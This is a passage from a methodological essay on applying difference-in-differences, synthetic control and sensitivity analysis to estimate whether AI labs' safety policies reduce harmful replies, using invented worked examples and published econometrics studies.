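Let P equal 1 when a lab has the policy and 0 when it does not, and let U do the same for the upgraded model. The rate of harm at a given lab in a given period is then

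harm = lab effect + period effect + a × P + b × U + error

The lab effect covers permanent differences between labs' rates, and the period effect covers changes shared by all labs. The policy's effect, τ in the earlier formula, is now a, and the upgrade's effect is b.

In the invented example, Lab A starts at 20, and Lab B falls from 18 to 15, which gives a period effect of −3. Lab A's second rate is 12, so 20 − 3 + a + b = 12 and a + b = −5. No other equation contains a or b, because P and U are both 0 for the other three rates.

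If P and U are equal in every lab and period, then a × P + b × U = (a + b) × P. Adding any number to a and subtracting it from b therefore leaves every predicted rate the same.

| Policy effect (a) | Upgrade effect (b) | Predicted rate at Lab A | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 17 − 5 + 0 = 12 | The policy did everything |
| 0 | −5 | 17 + 0 − 5 = 12 | The upgrade did everything |
| +2 | −7 | 17 + 2 − 7 = 12 | The policy did harm, and a good upgrade hid it |

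All three pairs fit the data perfectly, and so does (−2, −3), the pair the example has used so far. We know (−2, −3) is the right pair only because the example is invented.

The usual ways of strengthening a difference-in-differences do not solve this problem. Counting a million more conversations would measure the total of −5 more precisely, but every pair of policy and upgrade effects that adds up to −5 would still fit the data equally well. Adding a hundred labs would not help either if each adopted its policy and upgraded its model at the same time. A single lab that made only one of these changes would help more, provided that change had a similar effect at the other labs.

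Parallel trends before the policy cannot show how much of the combined effect is due to the policy, because neither a nor b affects any rate from that period. Five years of matching trends would only make −5 more credible as the combined effect.

Fixed effects, the lab and period terms in the formula, fail for a different reason. The lab term removes anything that stays constant at a lab, and the period term removes anything common to all labs in a period. The upgrade happens at one lab on one date, just like the policy, so neither term removes it.

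Adding U to the regression next to P cannot separate the upgrade's effect from the policy's, because the two columns are identical and the regression has no unique solution. Statistical software typically drops one of them. *The Revolution Will Be Hard to Evaluate* (Matthay, Hagan and colleagues, 2021), a study of how often social policies are adopted together, reports that this happened to some of the policies in its data. If the software drops U, it will print −5 next to the word "policy", and a careless reader will mistake the combined effect for the effect of the policy alone.

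### When the dates differ a little

If the policy and the upgrade arrive at different times, the two columns differ and a researcher can estimate a and b separately. The variance of the estimate of a is 1/(1 − R²) times what it would be if P were unrelated to U, the lab effects and the period effects, where R² is the share of the variation in P that those three together explain.

If P were unrelated to the other variables in the regression, the standard error of the estimated policy effect might be 1 harmful reply per 10,000 conversations, and the 95% confidence interval would extend about 2 on either side of the estimate. If the other variables explain 90% of the variation in P (an R² of 0.9), the variance of the estimate is 10 times as large, the standard error is 3.2 and the interval extends 6.2 on either side. With an R² of 0.98, the variance is 50 times as large, the standard error is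 7.1 and the interval extends 13.9. An estimated effect of −5 would be clearly distinguishable from zero in the first case, but not in the other two.

It does not take unusual dates to reach such values. Take monthly data on Lab A for a year before its policy and a year after, with Lab B as a comparison that has neither the policy nor the upgrade. Lab A upgrades its model some months after adopting the policy. If the errors are independent and equally variable, the formula gives these results:

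| Months from policy to upgrade | R² | Variance multiplied by | Standard error multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| No upgrade | 0.67 | 3 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 7.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 19.5 | 4.4 |
| 0 | 1 | No estimate | No estimate |

With a gap of one month, the estimate of a is the difference between Lab A and Lab B in that month, minus the average difference over the previous twelve. The other eleven months after the policy don't affect the estimate, because the new model is already in use. The estimate also includes the full effect of anything else that happened at either lab that month, such as a viral jailbreak or a school holiday.

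Daily data would not solve this problem. With a year of daily data on each side, a gap of eight days, like the one between version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and Claude Opus 4, gives an R² of about 0.986 and a variance about 70 times as large. Even that understates the problem, because harm on one day tends to resemble harm on the next, so those eight days carry less information than eight independent ones.

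### How common the problem is elsewhere

Researchers who study government policy often face near-aliasing. Matthay and colleagues assembled 13 databases of social policies, on subjects from tobacco control to family leave. For 65% of the 502 policies, the other policies in the same database could explain more than 90% of the variation, even before allowing for place and time effects.

To measure how much precision this loses, they simulated a health outcome on which the policy of interest had no effect, and estimated that effect while controlling for the other policies. They then shuffled each policy at random across places and dates and repeated the estimate. At the median, the variance was 57 times as large with the real dates as with the shuffled ones, which is roughly what the formula gives for an R² of 0.98. The inflation was as low as 7% for child tax rebates, but so large for some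 family leave policies that the estimates were useless. Some of it comes from controlling for dozens of policies at once (the firearms database has 134), so a study of AI labs that had to allow for only one upgrade might do better. But many of the social policies came years apart, and a lab that changes its policy and model together could be harder to study for that reason.

Even with many places to compare, the timing of changes may vary too little to separate their effects. In *Preparing for a future COVID-19 wave*, Aravindakshan, Boehnke and colleagues (2020) studied seven kinds of restriction, such as school closures and limits on meeting people, across the 16 German states. Seven measures allow 13,700 possible sequences, counting those that leave some measures out. The states' sequences varied too little to identify the effect of each measure, and no state introduced limits on meeting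 people first. The researchers therefore describe their results as associations, not causal effects.

### Leaving the upgrade out, or putting it in

When a safety policy and a model upgrade come close together, a researcher can ignore the upgrade and get a biased estimate, or control for it and get an imprecise one. Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2023), in *Methodological considerations for estimating policy effects in the context of co-occurring policies*, measured this bias and imprecision in a simulation where they knew the true effects. They took actual opioid death rates in the 50 US states from 1999 to 2016. In each run they picked 5 or 30 states at random, pretended that these had adopted two policies, and changed the death rates by a chosen amount, from 0 to 20%, for each policy. They varied the time between the two policies and generated 5,000 datasets for every combination of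 settings.

They then tried to recover the effect of one policy, the "primary" one, with two kinds of regression. One was a two-way fixed effects regression, which has the same form as the harm formula above. The other was an autoregressive model, which predicts each state's death rate partly from its rate the year before.

| Regression | Time between policies | Average bias if the other policy is left out |
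|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0–1 years | 82% |
| Autoregressive | 3–4 years or more | About −7% |
| Two-way fixed effects | 0–1 years | 90% |
| Two-way fixed effects | 3–4 years | 45% |

A bias of 82% means that a policy that cut deaths by 10% would appear to cut them by about 18%, because the estimate for the primary policy includes most of the other policy's effect. When Griffin and colleagues included both policies in the autoregressive model, the bias fell below 2% however close the dates were, but the variance was notably larger when the policies came within a year of each other.

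That encouraging result depends on conditions that AI labs do not meet. In the simulations, the two policies always started on slightly different dates, the gap varied from state to state, and in the basic set-up either policy could come first. When the primary policy always came first, the statistical model that included both policies overstated the primary policy's effect by 11% to 23% and understated the later policy's effect. Griffin and colleagues explain that a fixed order gives less information because the later policy never appears without the earlier one. If-then frameworks push labs towards a fixed order, since new models trigger the main safeguards.

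In the simulation, adding 5 or 10 states that had adopted only one of the two policies reduced bias and variance. The equivalent for AI labs would be adding data from a lab that upgraded only its model or changed only its safeguards.

### Using labs that changed one thing at a time

*Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Events* (Tsai, 2025) examines how much a researcher can learn when two changes happen together. Its opening example is a classic study of the minimum wage by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who compared fast-food employment in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour and cut its sales tax from 7% to 6%, and either change could have affected employment.

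Tsai derives a formula for the bias from ignoring such a second event. Applied to AI labs, with each effect the same everywhere, it is

estimate = a + b × (N₁ − N₀) + c × S

N₁ is the share of adopting labs that upgraded between the last period before the policy and the period of measurement, and N₀ is the same share among the comparison labs. The difference N₁ − N₀ determines how much of the upgrade's effect is included in the estimate, and Tsai calls that part the omitted event bias. In the last term, S is the share of adopting labs that have the upgrade by the period of measurement, whenever they got it, and c is the interaction, the amount by which the combined effect differs from a + b.

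For Lab A and Lab B, N₁ is 1, N₀ is 0 and S is 1, so the estimate is a + b + c. With a = −2, b = −3 and no interaction, the estimate is −5. If half of a larger comparison group had also upgraded, it would be −2 − 3 × 0.5 = −3.5. If all of that group had upgraded, the upgrade would cancel out and leave −2, the policy's true effect. An upgrade at the comparison labs therefore helps only if it changes harm there by the same amount as at Lab A.

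Tsai's estimator does not rely on this cancellation. Its first stage groups the units by the dates of both events and estimates the combined effect for each group, using only units that have so far experienced neither event as controls. Its second stage then separates out the policy's effect, using a method that depends on the order of the events.

Suppose Lab A upgrades in March and adopts its policy in June, while Lab C upgrades in March and adopts no policy. Compared with labs that did neither, harm in May is 3 lower at Lab A and 2 lower at Lab C. In July it is 6 lower at Lab A and 3 lower at Lab C. Between May and July, the reduction grew by 1 at Lab C from the upgrade alone. It grew by 3 at Lab A, so the policy accounts for the other 2.

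When the policy comes first, the researcher can observe its effect directly until the upgrade. Suppose Lab A adopts its policy in March and upgrades its model in June, and the policy lowers harm in May by 2. Another lab that also adopted in March but did not upgrade shows how the policy's effect changes after May. If the reduction in harm at that lab grows by 0.5 between May and July, the effect estimated by Tsai's method for Lab A in July is −2.5.

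Both calculations need two assumptions beyond the usual ones. "Parallel treatment effects" means that the effect of a March upgrade would have grown by the same amount at Lab A as at Lab C. The same must hold for the policy's effect when the policy comes first. "Additive effects" means that the policy and the upgrade do not interact, so c is zero. Both assumptions are hard to believe for AI labs. The labs' March upgrades are different models, and their effects on harm may change over time for different reasons, such as how quickly users find new jailbreaks.

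The method also cannot handle the case that a study of safety frameworks needs it to handle. Tsai states that the estimator cannot identify the policy's effect for units that experience both events in the same period, because there is no earlier period in which only one event had taken effect. With monthly data, a policy and an upgrade fall in the same period if they occur in the same calendar month.

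Tsai applies the method to minimum wages and teenage employment in the United States from 2010 to 2020. Over those years, about 96% of the states that raised their minimum wage also expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, compared with 58% of the other states. A standard difference-in-differences estimate of the effect of raising the minimum wage on teenage employment is −2.973 percentage points in the year after the increase. After adjusting for the Medicaid expansion, the estimate shrinks to −1.087 points and is no longer statistically significant.

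The correction looks a little too large. By Tsai's calculation, the bias in that year should be about 27% of the effect of the Medicaid expansion. A correction of nearly 1.9 points would imply that the expansion cut teenage employment by about 7 points, which is a lot for a health insurance programme. The expansion may partly reflect other differences between the states, and Tsai acknowledges that other state policies could confound it. The example is still strong evidence that ignoring a second event can change a study's conclusion. Checking earlier trends would not have revealed the problem, because the two policies were not significantly correlated before the wage increases.

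### Upgrades that differ from lab to lab

Even if some labs change one thing at a time, an ordinary regression that includes both the policy (P) and the model upgrade (U) can mix up their effects. *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille, 2022) proves that, in a regression with two treatments, the coefficient on the policy is the sum of two parts. The first is a weighted sum of the policy's effects at different labs and times, with weights that add up to 1 but can be negative. The second is a weighted sum of the upgrade's effects, with weights that add up to 0. This second part is zero if the upgrade has the same effect everywhere, but otherwise it contaminates the estimate of the policy's effect.

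Their simplest case has four groups and two periods, and it translates easily to four labs. Nobody has the policy or the upgrade at the start. Suppose the policy lowers harm by 2 wherever a lab adopts it, but the upgrades differ in quality:

| Lab | What it introduces | Effect of the policy | Effect of the upgrade | Change in harm, beyond the common trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | – | – | 0 |
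| 2 | Policy | −2 | – | −2 |
| 3 | Upgrade | – | −3 | −3 |
| 4 | Both | −2 | −7 | −9 |

The regression averages two differences-in-differences. Comparing Lab 2 with Lab 1 gives −2, the true effect. Comparing Lab 4 with Lab 3 gives −9 − (−3) = −6, which combines the policy's effect with the extra effect of Lab 4's better upgrade. The average is −4, twice the true effect, even though the regression controls for the upgrade.

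A comparison lab that has the upgrade throughout the study period can also contaminate the estimate. If the upgrade's effect fades during that period, perhaps because attackers learn to exploit the new model, harm at that lab rises and makes the other lab's policy look better than it is.

Controlling for the upgrade can therefore make the estimate worse. This seems to contradict Griffin and colleagues, but their opioid simulation assumed that a policy had the same effect in every state. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille let effects vary and found that including a second treatment can increase the largest possible bias. They re-examined a study of two rules for US daycare centres, one on staff numbers and one on directors' schooling. For the schooling rule, the largest possible bias was almost five times greater with both rules in the regression than with that rule alone. New AI models vary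 a great deal, so effects are more likely to differ between labs than to be the same.

The proposed alternative is to compare groups whose policy changes while everything else stays the same with groups that started from the same position and did not change. This avoids contamination but discards every case in which both treatments change at once. In the daycare study, it left few usable changes. For AI labs, it would discard the introduction of the ASL-3 safeguards with Claude Opus 4, the kind of event a researcher would most like to study.

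Refining the regression cannot solve this problem. The proof assumes that no treatment is an exact copy of another. In an earlier version of the paper, de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfoeuille discuss US states that legalised medical marijuana and later recreational marijuana. They write that parallel trends alone can identify only the combined effect of the two laws, and that isolating the effect of the later law requires a further assumption about how the earlier law's effect changes over time.

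### Putting limits on the upgrade's effect

A researcher can set limits on the policy's effect, a, without knowing the upgrade's effect, b, exactly. Since a + b = −5, any limits on b imply limits on a. If the upgrade lowered harm by between 1 and 6, then b lies between −6 and −1, and a lies between −4 and +1. The policy may have prevented up to 4 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations, or it may have added up to 1. Wu's case of a negligible alias is the extreme version of this approach, in which b is assumed to be zero.

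By the same arithmetic, the policy reduced harm if and only if the upgrade alone would have lowered the rate by less than 5. A reader who finds it implausible that a single upgrade would lower the rate by 5 or more can conclude that the policy helped, without estimating either effect precisely.

Sampling error widens the range of possible values for a. If the 95% confidence interval for the combined effect runs from −7 to −3 and the limits on b stay the same, a could be anywhere between −6 and +3.

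Limits on b could come from the lab's own history. Suppose Lab A upgraded its model five times under an unchanged policy, and harm fell by 1 to 6 each time relative to Lab B. That would reasonably support the range above. But an upgrade that triggers new safeguards is probably not typical. Under an if-then framework, the trigger is an unusually capable model, whose effect on harm could fall outside the range of earlier upgrades.

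A researcher can also test the old and new models with identical safeguards, or with none. OpenAI did this when it compared how Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol behaved in hacking exercises with production safeguards off for both. These tests measure the difference between the models directly, but only on tasks the tester chose. To turn the results into a limit on harmful replies per 10,000 conversations, a researcher would also need to know how often users attempt anything similar.

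A weaker assumption is that the upgrade did not increase harm. Then b is at most 0, and the policy's benefit is at most 5. But even this assumption is disputable, because a more capable model can give more effective help to people who misuse it. If b were +2, the policy's effect would be −7, and the combined figure of −5 would understate the policy's benefit.

Before choosing limits, the researcher has to decide which upgrade b refers to. For the model that Lab A released, b is −3 and the policy's effect is −2. For the model that Lab A would have released without the policy, b is −1 and the policy's full effect is −4. The researcher cannot measure this second value of b by testing the released model, because the lab never built the other one.

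The policy's effect may also depend on which model it is applied to. If the policy and the upgrade always occur together, the data give only the sum a + b + c = −5, where a is the effect of the policy alone, b is the effect of the upgrade alone, and c is their interaction. Suppose the policy is a filter that blocks one in seven harmful replies. It would cut the old model's rate from 17 to about 14.6, a fall of 2.4, but it cuts the new model's rate from 14 to 12, a fall of only 2, because the new model gives fewer harmful replies to block. So a is −2.4, b is −3 and c is +0.4.

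Subtracting b from −5 then gives a + c, or −2, which is the filter's effect on the new model. The range from −4 to +1 remains valid for this effect, provided the limits on b describe an upgrade without the filter. To estimate the effect the filter would have had on the old model, the researcher also needs limits on c. If c can be anywhere between −2 and +2, the range for a widens to between −6 and +3.

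## Whether other labs show what would have happened without the policy

So far, we have assumed that with neither the policy nor the new model, Lab A would have seen the same fall of 3 as Lab B. This assumption is harder to trust with real labs, because a comparison lab may have its own safety framework or respond to what the adopting lab does, and its users and models may be changing at a different pace.

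### Why few labs qualify

The labs most similar to an adopting lab tend to adopt safety frameworks too, often at about the same time. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its first version four days before the Seoul summit opened. Meta published one a week before the Paris summit, and xAI published a draft the day the Paris summit began.

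Anthropic adopted its policy in September 2023, 90 days before OpenAI had a framework, 241 days before Google DeepMind did and 503 days before Meta did. These gaps had all closed by May 2025, when Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards reached users and the policy was most likely to start affecting them. By then OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published a framework or a draft, so none of them was still untreated. A researcher could instead count a lab as untreated until it switches on classifiers similar to Anthropic's, but would then need to know what each lab was running and when.

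Laws further reduce the number of untreated labs. *Choosing an analytic approach* (Stone, Schuler and colleagues, 2025), a guide to evaluating US state policies, notes that a federal policy that takes effect in every state at once may leave no comparison group. The new rules in California and the European Union similarly cover several large AI developers from the same dates.

Some labs have no framework, but they may be poor comparisons for labs that have one. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) describes a weaker form of parallel trends that has to hold only among units with similar characteristics. A researcher might compare only labs with equally capable models and a similar share of business customers. This requires some labs with those characteristics but no framework, and there are none if every lab with a highly capable model has one.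 The framework must also not affect the characteristics used for matching, but it may affect model capability, because it can influence which models a lab trains and releases.

A lab's reasons for adopting a policy can also bias the comparison. Stone and colleagues note that states with many overdose deaths may be more likely to pass laws to reduce them. A lab that adopts a framework because its managers have come to care more about safety might have improved faster than its rivals anyway, so the comparison would overstate the policy's effect. If a lab adopts one because its models are becoming more dangerous, the comparison would understate the effect.

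### When one lab's policy affects another

Spillovers among AI labs are likely and can bias the estimate in either direction. Suppose that Lab A's policy lowers its rate of harmful replies by 2 per 10,000 conversations, and that without the policy or the event in each row below, both labs' rates would have changed by the same amount.

| What else happens | Estimated effect | Compared with the true −2 |
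|---|---|---|
| Lab B adopts an equally effective policy after the same summit, or because the same law requires it | −2 − (−2) = 0 | Policy looks useless |
| Lab B copies some of Lab A's filters and lowers its own rate by 1 | −2 − (−1) = −1 | Benefit looks too small |
| A law that covers only Lab A leads it to add other safeguards, which lower its rate by 1 | −2 − 1 = −3 | Benefit looks too large |
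| Users whom Lab A refuses take their requests to Lab B and raise its rate by 2 | −2 − 2 = −4 | Benefit looks too large |

If the labs are the same size, the policy in the last row prevents no harm overall, because Lab A produces 2 fewer harmful replies per 10,000 conversations and Lab B produces 2 more. Yet the estimate is −4, twice the true effect on Lab A. The bias would be larger with a smaller comparison lab. If Lab B had a quarter of Lab A's traffic, the same requests would add about 8 to its rate, and the estimate would be −10.

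A researcher could look for users switching labs by checking whether Lab B's rate rises just after Lab A tightens its safeguards, especially for the kinds of request that Lab A now refuses. Choosing a comparison lab whose users are unlikely to switch would reduce the problem, but a lab whose users differ that much from Lab A's is also less likely to follow a parallel trend.

### Labs that adopt at different dates

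When labs adopt a policy at different times (staggered adoption), a late adopter can serve as a comparison for an early one until the late adopter's own policy begins. The usual two-way fixed effects regression is a problem here because it also uses the early adopter, whose policy is already in force, as a control for the late one. Callaway notes that economists call these "forbidden comparisons".

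They bias the estimate when the policy's effect changes over time. In the next example, neither lab's harm rate would have changed without the policy. The policy lowers the harm rate by 1 in its first period and by 4 in its second, perhaps because the lab gets better at running its filters.

| Harmful replies per 10,000 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early adopter (policy from period 2) | 20 | 19 | 16 |
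| Late adopter (policy from period 3) | 18 | 18 | 17 |

Between periods 1 and 2, the early adopter's rate falls by 1 and the late adopter's does not change, so the comparison gives −1, the true effect. Between periods 2 and 3, the late adopter's rate falls by 1 while the early adopter's falls by 3 as its policy becomes more effective. Using the early adopter as the control gives −1 − (−3) = +2. The regression averages the two results and gives +0.5, which would suggest that the policy increased harm, although the policy reduced harm at both labs in every period it was in force.

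The same result can be written as a weighted sum of the policy's three effects:

estimate = 1 × (−1) − ½ × (−4) + ½ × (−1) = +0.5

The early adopter's second-period effect has a negative weight, so a larger benefit in that period makes the policy look worse. Roth and colleagues explain that negative weights tend to fall on early adopters late in the study. Among AI labs, that would mean Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 and 2026, when they had their strictest safeguards. If the policy's effect were the same at every lab and in every period, the negative weights would not bias the estimate, because all the weights add up to 1.

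Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, avoid forbidden comparisons by estimating a separate effect for each group of adopters in each period. A group consists of all the units that adopt at the same time. For a group that adopts in period g, the effect in period t is

effect(g, t) = (group's change from g − 1 to t) − (comparison group's change from g − 1 to t)

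The comparison group contains only units that never adopt or, if every unit eventually adopts, units that have not adopted by period t. The researcher then chooses how to average the separate effects, for example by weighting every group equally.

For the two labs above, this method gives one estimate, −1 for the early adopter in period 2. It can't estimate effects in period 3 because no untreated lab is left. If a third lab never adopted the policy and its rate stayed at 15, the method would recover all three effects: −1 and −4 for the early adopter, and −1 for the late one. The method therefore prevents a misleading answer, but it still needs untreated labs for comparison.

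Callaway and Sant'Anna also assume that a unit keeps its policy once it has adopted one. A lab that publishes a framework and later removes its main commitments may violate this assumption, and Zhu's findings suggest that this is a real concern. Roth and colleagues describe other estimators that let a policy switch on and off, but some of these require that past policies have no lasting effect. A safeguard trained into a model probably fails that requirement, because it stays in the model after the lab changes its policy.

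Avoiding forbidden comparisons does not make the trends parallel either. Callaway and Sant'Anna tried their method on state minimum wages and teenage employment from 2001 to 2007. They found that higher minimum wages tended to reduce employment, whereas a two-way fixed effects regression with separate time effects for each region showed no reduction. But they also found evidence against parallel trends, and they advise caution about the result.

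If labs all adopt policies on the same date, researchers avoid forbidden comparisons, but the age of the policy and the calendar date then change together, as Rubinstein, Schuler and colleagues (2026) point out in *State policy heterogeneity analyses*. If several labs adopted frameworks at the Paris summit and harm fell a year later, researchers could not tell whether the policies had taken a year to work or whether conditions in 2026 had made them more effective. When adoption dates are staggered, policy age and calendar date vary separately, but early adopters may differ from late ones, so the two explanations are still hard to distinguish.

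### Combining several labs into one comparison

When no single lab resembles the adopter, a weighted average of several might. Synthetic control uses such an average, and Stone and colleagues list it as a method for one treated state with more than one comparison state. The researcher chooses weights so that the average matches the adopter's level and trend before the policy, then assumes that the same average shows what would have happened afterwards without the policy. In the standard version, the weights are not negative and add up to 1.

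Suppose the record for Labs A and B goes back four periods, and data are also available for Lab D, which has no policy either.

| Harmful replies per 10,000 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | After the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 27 | 26 | 21 | 20 | 12 |
| Lab B | 24 | 22 | 21 | 18 | 15 |
| Lab D | 30 | 30 | 21 | 22 | 20 |
| Half B, half D | 27 | 26 | 21 | 20 | 17.5 |

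Neither Lab B nor Lab D follows Lab A closely, but their average matches Lab A exactly in all four earlier periods. The average then falls to 17.5, compared with 12 for Lab A, so the estimate is 12 − 17.5 = −5.5.

Synthetic control needs data from many periods before the policy, because weights can match a few periods by luck. It also needs several labs without the policy, some with higher rates than Lab A and some with lower. If Lab A's rate were higher than every other lab's, no ordinary weighted average of their rates could match it. Stone and colleagues describe an augmented version that allows negative weights to improve the match, but this means extrapolating beyond anything observed in the comparison labs. They also warn that synthetic control cannot handle gaps in the data. If a lab stopped publishing the measure for one period, the researcher would have to drop that lab or fill in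 the missing figure.

A good match on the earlier figures would be less reassuring for AI labs than for states, because those figures describe models that Lab A has since replaced, and the new model may respond differently to the same users and attacks. The −5.5 still combines the effect of the policy with that of the upgrade. Antonelli, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Autoregressive models for panel data causal inference*, found both synthetic control and difference-in-differences hard to apply to state opioid laws, because states introduced several policies over time and there are few states to study, though more than there are AI labs.

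If the match is imperfect, the researcher can allow for some drift. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (2026) proposes setting a limit on how far the treated unit may drift from its comparison units over time, and widening the confidence interval to cover the largest bias this drift could cause. This method would suit a lab growing faster than its rivals, provided the drift is gradual.

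Matching on a single earlier period can make the comparison worse. Suppose a researcher chooses a comparison lab because its rate just before the policy was 20, the same as Lab A's, but its usual rate is 16 and it had just had a bad month. When its rate returns to 16, the researcher mistakes the fall of 4 for a general improvement and underestimates the policy's benefit by 4 points. Roth and colleagues report that matching on past outcomes can create this bias even when the unmatched groups would have followed parallel trends.

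### Levels, percentages and different rates of growth

The unit of measurement matters especially when the labs' usage grows at different rates. In the next example, Lab A adopts a policy that has no effect.

| | Lab A before | Lab A after | Lab B before | Lab B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (millions) | 50 | 75 | 10 | 20 |
| Harmful incidents | 100 | 150 | 20 | 40 |
| Incidents per million conversations | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

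Incidents rise from 100 to 150 at Lab A and from 20 to 40 at Lab B. A difference-in-differences in levels therefore suggests that the policy caused 30 incidents. In percentages, the policy seems to have prevented a quarter of the 200 incidents that Lab A would have had if its count had also doubled. The rate per million conversations does not change at either lab, so comparing rates correctly gives an effect of zero.

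A pre-trend test could pass even in the wrong unit. If both labs had grown slowly before the policy, incidents might have changed little at both, whether measured in levels or in percentages. The two measures would conflict only when the labs' growth rates diverged.

Using rates removes the effect of growth when each conversation is equally likely to cause harm, but it can still matter whether the labs' rates would have fallen by the same amount or by the same proportion. Suppose Lab A's rate falls from 20 to 12 while a much safer comparison lab's falls from 2 to 1. If both rates would have fallen by 1 point without the policy, Lab A's would have reached 19, so the policy lowered it by 7. If both would have halved, Lab A's would have reached 10, so the policy raised it by 2.

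Roth and colleagues report a proof that parallel trends can hold for every such choice of scale essentially only if the units divide into one group in which adoption is as good as random and another in which the distribution of outcomes without the policy stays the same over time. Neither condition describes AI labs well, so a researcher needs a reason for the chosen scale. Levels make sense if, for example, a new jailbreak adds roughly the same number of harmful replies per 10,000 conversations at every lab, while percentage changes make sense if better training removes a similar share of each lab's harmful replies.

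### What matching earlier trends can show

A pre-trend test checks whether the groups moved in parallel before the policy. It can expose a bad comparison, but passing it is weak evidence that the comparison is good. Roth and colleagues repeat other economists' example of the average heights of boys and girls, which rise in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. Nobody should conclude from this that bar mitzvahs make boys taller. Similarly, when a safety policy arrives with a model upgrade, parallel trends beforehand don't show which of the two caused a later change.

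The test for parallel trends can also miss a difference in trends that existed before the policy. It treats the trends as parallel unless there is strong evidence that they aren't, so noisy data make it easier to pass. Suppose the gap between Labs A and B would shrink by 3.9 in each period without any policy, and the researcher measures each change in the gap with a standard error of 2. A test on one change from before the policy would miss this drift about half the time, yet the drift would account for 3.9 of an estimated reduction of 5.

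*Pretest with Caution* (Roth 2022) examines how serious these problems are in published research. Roth found 70 papers in three leading economics journals that plotted effects before and after a policy, and had usable data for 12 of them. For each of the 12, he calculated the bias that would result if the groups had been drifting apart at a constant rate. A drift that the usual test would detect only half the time could produce a large bias. In the worst case, the bias was larger than the paper's estimated effect, and a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

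In most of Roth's calculations, the bias was larger among datasets that passed the test for earlier drift. If Lab A's rate happens to be unusually high in the last period before the policy, it hides an earlier downward drift relative to Lab B, so the data pass the test. The high rate also exaggerates the fall that follows. Roth found that this selection could add as much as 103% to the original bias in the first period after a policy. The same mechanism applies to AI labs, but the figures may differ because his main calculations cover only straight-line drifts in published papers.

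A pre-trend test can miss drift even in a large sample. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports that, in simulations with a sample of 1,000, a pre-trend test missed a drift of 0.05 standard deviations per period 37% of the time. A study of AI labs would have a much smaller sample, perhaps a dozen units.

Some newer tests reverse the burden of proof, so the data pass only if they give strong evidence that any difference before the policy was small. *Difference-in-differences with as few as two cross-sectional units* (2024) says that one such test addresses low power but still cannot detect a violation that begins after the policy.

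If the labs' earlier trends differ, a researcher might give each lab its own straight-line trend and measure the policy's effect as the departure from it. Griffin, Schuler and colleagues (2021) warn in *Moving beyond the classic difference-in-differences model* that such trend terms can absorb part of the policy's effect, particularly if that effect changes over time. This could happen with a safeguard that improves gradually. A straight line would also fit an upgrade badly, because users get the new model all at once.

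### How large a departure the result can survive

Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, developed the method that Callaway used to measure how far trends could depart from parallel before a result no longer held. Their main rule is to assume that, after the policy, the trend gap changes from one period to the next by at most M times the largest such change before the policy.

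In the four earlier periods of the synthetic control example, Lab A's rate minus Lab B's was 3, 4, 0 and 2, so the gap changed by +1, −4 and +2. Suppose these changes came from model upgrades at either lab, with no change of policy. The largest change in either direction is 4. Setting M = 1 assumes that the trend gap g after the policy is no larger than this, so g lies between −4 and +4. Assuming no anticipation or spillover, the policy's effect is −5 − g, which lies between −9 and −1, so the policy reduced harm, but perhaps only slightly.

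| M | Possible trend gap | Range for the policy's effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (parallel trends) | 0 | −5 |
| 0.5 | −2 to +2 | −7 to −3 |
| 1 | −4 to +4 | −9 to −1 |
| 1.25 | −5 to +5 | −10 to 0 |
| 1.5 | −6 to +6 | −11 to +1 |

The conclusion fails at M = 1.25, the breakdown value, beyond which a difference in trends could explain the whole estimate. The true effect in the invented example, −2, lies inside the range for M = 1 but outside the range for M = 0.5, which assumes that the new upgrade could move the gap only half as much as the largest earlier one.

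These ranges leave out sampling error. If the 95% confidence interval for the estimate runs from −7 to −3, simply adding the possible trend gap widens it to −11 to +1 when M = 1, and the conclusion fails once M reaches 0.75. Rambachan and Roth's method also accounts for error in measuring the earlier changes.

Breakdown values can be low in practice. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (2026), which studies Google and Reddit, reports breakdown values of 0.30 for the average effect on comments per day and 0.50 for the number of people commenting. Those figures include sampling error, so the relevant comparison is 0.75, not 1.25. The invented result is fairly robust by that standard, but an unusually large upgrade could still overturn it.

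The range also widens with time. The rule limits how much the trend gap can change in each period, so with M = 1 the gap could reach 8 after two periods. If the estimate were still −5, the policy's effect could be between −13 and +3. Waiting longer to see whether a safety policy works may therefore make the answer less certain, particularly if the labs keep upgrading their models.

Knowing the direction of a departure narrows the range. Rambachan and Roth suggest restricting the departure's sign when another policy change happens at the same time and researchers can predict the direction of its effect. If the upgrade could only have reduced harm, and nothing else made the labs' trends differ, g cannot be positive, and the range for M = 1 shrinks to between −5 and −1. This rules out larger benefits but does not raise the breakdown value, because the upgrade could still explain the entire fall.

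Two comparison labs can also put limits on the policy's effect without any earlier data. Roth and colleagues describe a method that assumes the treated group's trend without the treatment would have been between those of two comparison groups. Suppose Lab B, which kept its old model, improved by 3, while another lab without a policy released an excellent new model and improved by 7. If Lab A's upgrade alone would have produced an improvement between 3 and 7, its rate would have fallen to between 13 and 17 without the policy, so the policy's effect is between −5 and −1. These limits are only as reliable as the judgement that Lab A's new model was no better than the other lab's.

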